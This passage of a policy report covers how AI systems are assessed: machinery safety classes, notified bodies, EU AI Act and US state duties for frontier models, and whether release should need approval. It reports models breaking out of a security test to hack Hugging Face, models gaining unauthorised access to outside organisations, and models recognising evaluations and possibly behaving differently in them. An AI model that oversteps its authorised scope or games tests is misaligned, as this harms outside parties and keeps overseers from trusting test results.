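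The scheme doesn't include a test for deciding between Classes II and III, so the choice depends largely on the judgement of whoever assigns the class. ISO and IEC planned the successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. A technical specification can contain requirements that a manufacturer can claim to meet, whereas a technical report only provides information. But TS 22440 is not a harmonised European standard, so meeting it would not create a presumption of conformity with EU law.

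### An assessor's own list

In ship classification, one assessor has written its own list of the documents it wants to see. Bureau Veritas, a French company that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them, names 18 in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). The guidelines exclude language models, cybersecurity and the integration of a learned component into a larger system.

| Subject | Documents | Details it recommends |
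|---|---|---|
| Operation | 1 operational context; 2 functional analysis; 3 human oversight and automation; 4 roles and responsibilities | Limits and emergency procedures; conflicts of interest among the people involved |
| Risk | 5 risk assessment; 6 mitigation layers; 7 bias assessment; 8 impact assessment; 9 reassessment | Reasons for leaving out a protective measure |
| Data | 10 collection; 11 preprocessing | Origin, known biases, acceptance criteria for each processing step |
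| Model | 12 design; 13 evaluation | Reasons for choosing the model; pass marks and their justification |
| System development | 14 validation; 15 technical environment; 16 implementation | Tests in normal, degraded and failed states |
| Use | 17 monitoring; 18 maintenance | Tracking of inputs and outputs; updates to data and model |

The list overlaps heavily with Annex IV of the AI Act, but some of its details are more useful to a sceptical assessor. For example, a company that supplies the data and also takes part in the evaluation must disclose this, and an independent team can then review the data. But all 18 items are documents, and the list doesn't include the data sets or the trained model, so it corresponds to the first stage of access under the AI Act.

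The developer should evaluate the model on eight qualities, including performance, robustness and explainability. The guidance mentions SHAP as a possible method for explainability. The developer chooses the metric and the pass mark for each quality and has to justify both.

A specimen evaluation in the guidance shows why an assessor should read such reports closely. The model passes a robustness test on deliberately disturbed images because its average score is 0.88 and the pass mark is 0.85, but its lowest score is 0.83. An assessor should ask which conditions produced that score. The model also passes on validation data with an accuracy of 0.918 against a pass mark of 0.90, which means it is wrong about eight times in 100. These figures only illustrate the format, but they are far from the failure rates in the table of safety integrity levels.

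### Whether notified bodies can do the work

Locherer and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that there might be too few notified bodies for AI safety components. Each body needs a designation for this field before it can start work. Locherer and colleagues also doubt that the bodies have the methods they need, because no systematic approach to assessing AI is as widely accepted as the approaches for conventional software.

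The structure of the notified bodies' coordination group somewhat supports the doubts about expertise. European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) lists groups for woodworking machines, presses, refuse trucks and vehicle lifts, among others. There is a group for safety components but none for AI, and an ad hoc working group prepared the answers on learned systems. The field is clearly new to many notified bodies, though this doesn't show that individual bodies lack AI specialists.

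Two of those answers reduce the workload. If a machine contains a learned safety system, the notified body assesses only that system. A machinery body also doesn't need a full designation under the AI Act, but it must meet four of the Act's conditions for notified bodies, which concern independence, professional competence and having enough staff who know the relevant kinds of AI.

The Commission's expert group endorsed both answers in November 2025, before the Omnibus. The second took its wording from Article 43 of the AI Act, which no longer applies to machinery, so its legal basis is now doubtful. The Omnibus also introduced codes that specify which kinds of AI a body is competent to assess under the Act, including one for image and video systems. Machinery was the first entry in Section A and has been removed, so the codes for product laws start at the second. A member state can still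 examine a body's knowledge of AI when it designates the body under the Machinery Regulation, but the new codes don't require it to.

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations expressed concern that people would interpret the new provisions differently. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the associations asked to delay independent assessment of learned safety components until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide had settled the topic. ETUC opposed the delay. The title of a later version from January 2026, CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), no longer mentions AI.

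The associations have a point about uncertainty, since a manufacturer can't plan an assessment without knowing whether its product needs one. But a delay tied to an unfinished guide would have had no fixed end, and in the meantime some manufacturers could have approved their own learned safety functions. The Omnibus kept 20 January 2027 as the date for independent assessment, so the first notified bodies may have to judge such systems up to 18 months before the AI requirements apply.

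## General-purpose AI models: safety documents without a certificate

A sensor that stops a palletising robot has a single function, which an assessor can test. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Their manufacturers, usually called developers, can't list in advance everything customers will ask for. Neither the EU nor the United States certifies these models before release. The largest developers must instead write documents about the risks, and they supply most of the evidence themselves.

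### Why product certification fits badly

A hazard analysis starts from a product's intended use, and a safety case covers deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). But a general-purpose model is used in thousands of contexts. Its skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps both a bank's security team and a criminal who wants to rob the bank.

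Nobody has agreed on an acceptable failure rate either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with several AI laws, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident and instead sorts models into tiers by what they can do. The tiers for cyberattacks range from offering help with known methods to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. These tiers resemble the severity ratings in a hazard analysis more than the failure rates in the table of safety integrity levels. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory.

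New versions also arrive quickly. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for GPT-6 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Even an unchanged model can become more capable when users connect it to better tools, so OpenAI treats the results of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

### The Model Report and the EU AI Office

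The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk products. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains. The Act classes the most advanced models as having "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

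The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice from 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission lets signatories use it to show compliance, and most of the relevant developers have signed. Its safety chapter requires developers to submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the test results, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. It must also justify the release by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to confirm a failure rate, but they can show a reader that a test was too easy or strangely scored.

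The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission says it will normally talk to a developer first. If that isn't enough, the Office can demand information, evaluate the model itself, require measures against a risk, and have the model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act also allows a fine for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. For an evaluation, the Office can appoint independent experts and ask for more technical access than customers get, including source code. The Commission may also interview company staff and has opened a channel for whistleblowers (Fortune, 2026).

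Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' advice. The last question is useful because a company can truthfully report that experts reviewed a model without mentioning that it ignored their advice.

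Later questions concerned specific incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into both companies. By November the Commission had asked them how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

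Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mostly governs models on the market, and OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

The Office's ability to check what it receives is also in doubt. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and say they want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

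### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

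New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same model and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A developer can satisfy several laws with much the same text. OpenAI uses its framework as both the one required by California's SB 53 and the public summary for the EU Code. Its Model Report also serves as the transparency report that California requires. This saves work, but a mistake in the original analysis reaches every authority.

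### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new and complex ways.

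OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model from training to release in three stages: research, use by employees, and release to customers. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. The process covers the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened.

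Most of the people who judge the evidence work for OpenAI. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders test the most capable models before release. After the Hugging Face attack, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. These outside reviews are valuable, but they depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

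| Document | Who reads it | Who may check it | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation and Model Report | AI Office | AI Office and experts it appoints | Required safety measures, a fine, withdrawal or recall |
| SB 53 framework and transparency report | The public | California's Attorney General, by going to court | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act documents | The public and a new state office | That office and New York's Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
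| System card | The public | Testers to whom the developer gives access | Usually a correction; a penalty if it breaks one of these laws |
| OpenAI safety case | Company reviewers | The advisory group and the board committee | OpenAI may stop training or delay release |

### What the claims about GPT-6 Astra rest on

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the company's launch announcement contain claims that an outsider could check to very different degrees.

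| Claim | What it rests on | What an assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | A test modelled on the Hugging Face incident | The test and the model |
| Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort | Testing by an outside organisation, Apollo Research | The samples and Apollo's criteria |
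| How often Astra reasons about how its work will be graded | Access to the text that the model writes while it reasons | The full text, which ordinary users don't see |
| Some of the alignment tests did not exist until after training | OpenAI's word | Dated development records |

The first claim is OpenAI's headline result. OpenAI states that the older model ran without its production safeguards, so 48% is not the rate that customers would have seen. The meaning of 0% depends on the number of attempts. By the 3/T rule, 300 attempts without a failure would rule out only rates above 1%. At a 1% rate, a model given a million such tasks a day would overstep its limits 10,000 times.

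This result also depends on the fourth claim. If Astra had trained on similar scenarios, passing would prove little, just as a sensor that passes its test may have learned to recognise only the standard test cylinder. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added details about which tests it had built after training. It also acknowledged that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This describes the evidence fairly and would have been useful in the launch announcement.

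Some test results can't be produced without access to the model's internals. In its capability tests, OpenAI uses probes, usually classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify answers that Astra refused to give. It counts these refusals as successes so that a model doesn't look harmless because it declined to help. An outsider who sees only the final score can't tell how much of it came from refusals. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* recommends judging the quality of a safety document separately from confidence in its evidence, since a well-organised document may still not give readers access to that evidence.

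### When a model recognises a test

Test results support a claim about ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way there as in tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring cars on the road, and investigators could later find the responsible code because programmers had written it. A trained model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would find no line of code responsible.

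Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. OpenAI found more signs than before that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in a November 2026 review. Forkast gives the 41.1% figure for Astra.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. But suppose that a model recognises 41% of 300 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 177 tests then provide evidence about ordinary use, and a perfect result rules out rates of misbehaviour above 1.7% instead of 1%. More testing could make up for this modest loss. The loss is much worse if the model recognises mainly the dangerous scenarios, which tend to look the most artificial. It could then pass every test of dangerous behaviour and still misbehave in use, and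 repeating the same kind of test wouldn't help. The measured awareness may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

This is a stronger argument for looking inside a system than any in the earlier cases. A pedestrian detector may fail on a type of picture that nobody tested, but it doesn't behave differently because an assessor is watching. However, the right to look inside is only as useful as the available tools, which did poorly in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues. Reading models' written reasoning is easier, but Forkast reports that Astra's reasoning had become more opaque.

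An assessor could learn more from records of real use. OpenAI replays records of its employees' programming work to see how a new model would behave, and these should be harder for the model to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. An outside assessor could do the same with a random sample that the developer didn't choose. The AI Office may be moving towards closer access, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

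### Licensed evaluators and the power to block a model

American bills from 2026 differ on who should evaluate models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed two California bills on OpenAI's behalf after the legislature had passed them. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, but neither bill would license the model itself.

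A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's October article, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision that overrides some state laws.

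| Proposal or law | Do evaluators need official recognition? | When can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Designation for organisations in the scheme | Deals with assessors, not releases |
| California AB 1405 | Registration for AI auditors | Deals with auditors, not releases |
| Anthropic's federal draft | No licence | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
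| EU AI Act, for comparison | The AI Office evaluates models or appoints experts | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under its enforcement powers |

If evaluators don't need a licence or something similar, a developer could choose an inexperienced or lenient one. But such a requirement might leave too few evaluators, which is also a concern for learned safety components in machinery. The court test in Anthropic's draft would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but "imminent" is a demanding standard. A model that could help someone build a weapon over several months might not meet it, and the government would probably need the developer's evidence to prove its case.

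### Whether a model should need approval before release

The case for approval starts with the scale of the possible harm and the difficulty of undoing a release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall parameters that it has published. Developers also have a commercial interest in the release decision. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach its highest threshold for cyberattack abilities (*Path to Astra* explains the decision), and two days later it published the system card. OpenAI itself had judged both how dangerous the model was and whether its safeguards were sufficient. Unlike Boeing, it chose the more serious rating and deserves credit for that, but the public shouldn't have to depend on developers making that choice. Lehane himself writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for these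 risks.

Opponents can reply that an authority would have no standard to apply. Without an agreed failure rate or list of uses, approval would depend on the judgement of officials who have less expertise and fewer staff than the developer. Approval could also take too long, since RDW spent about 18 months on one driver assistance system, while OpenAI released a successor to Astra in under three months. Delay would reduce safety if, as Lehane expects, defenders have only a limited time to repair weak systems before attackers get similar tools. A check at release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

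The second set of arguments shows that a general certificate of safety would be premature, since nobody could define what it certified. The arguments are much weaker against a narrower rule that would let an authority hold back a model until outsiders had checked specific claims. These outsiders could try to steal the model's parameters, repeat the main tests with new scenarios, and use dated records to confirm which tests came after training. None of this requires a full understanding of how the model works. For the most capable models, the checks should begin before employees use them with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI already requires an internal review at that point, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.
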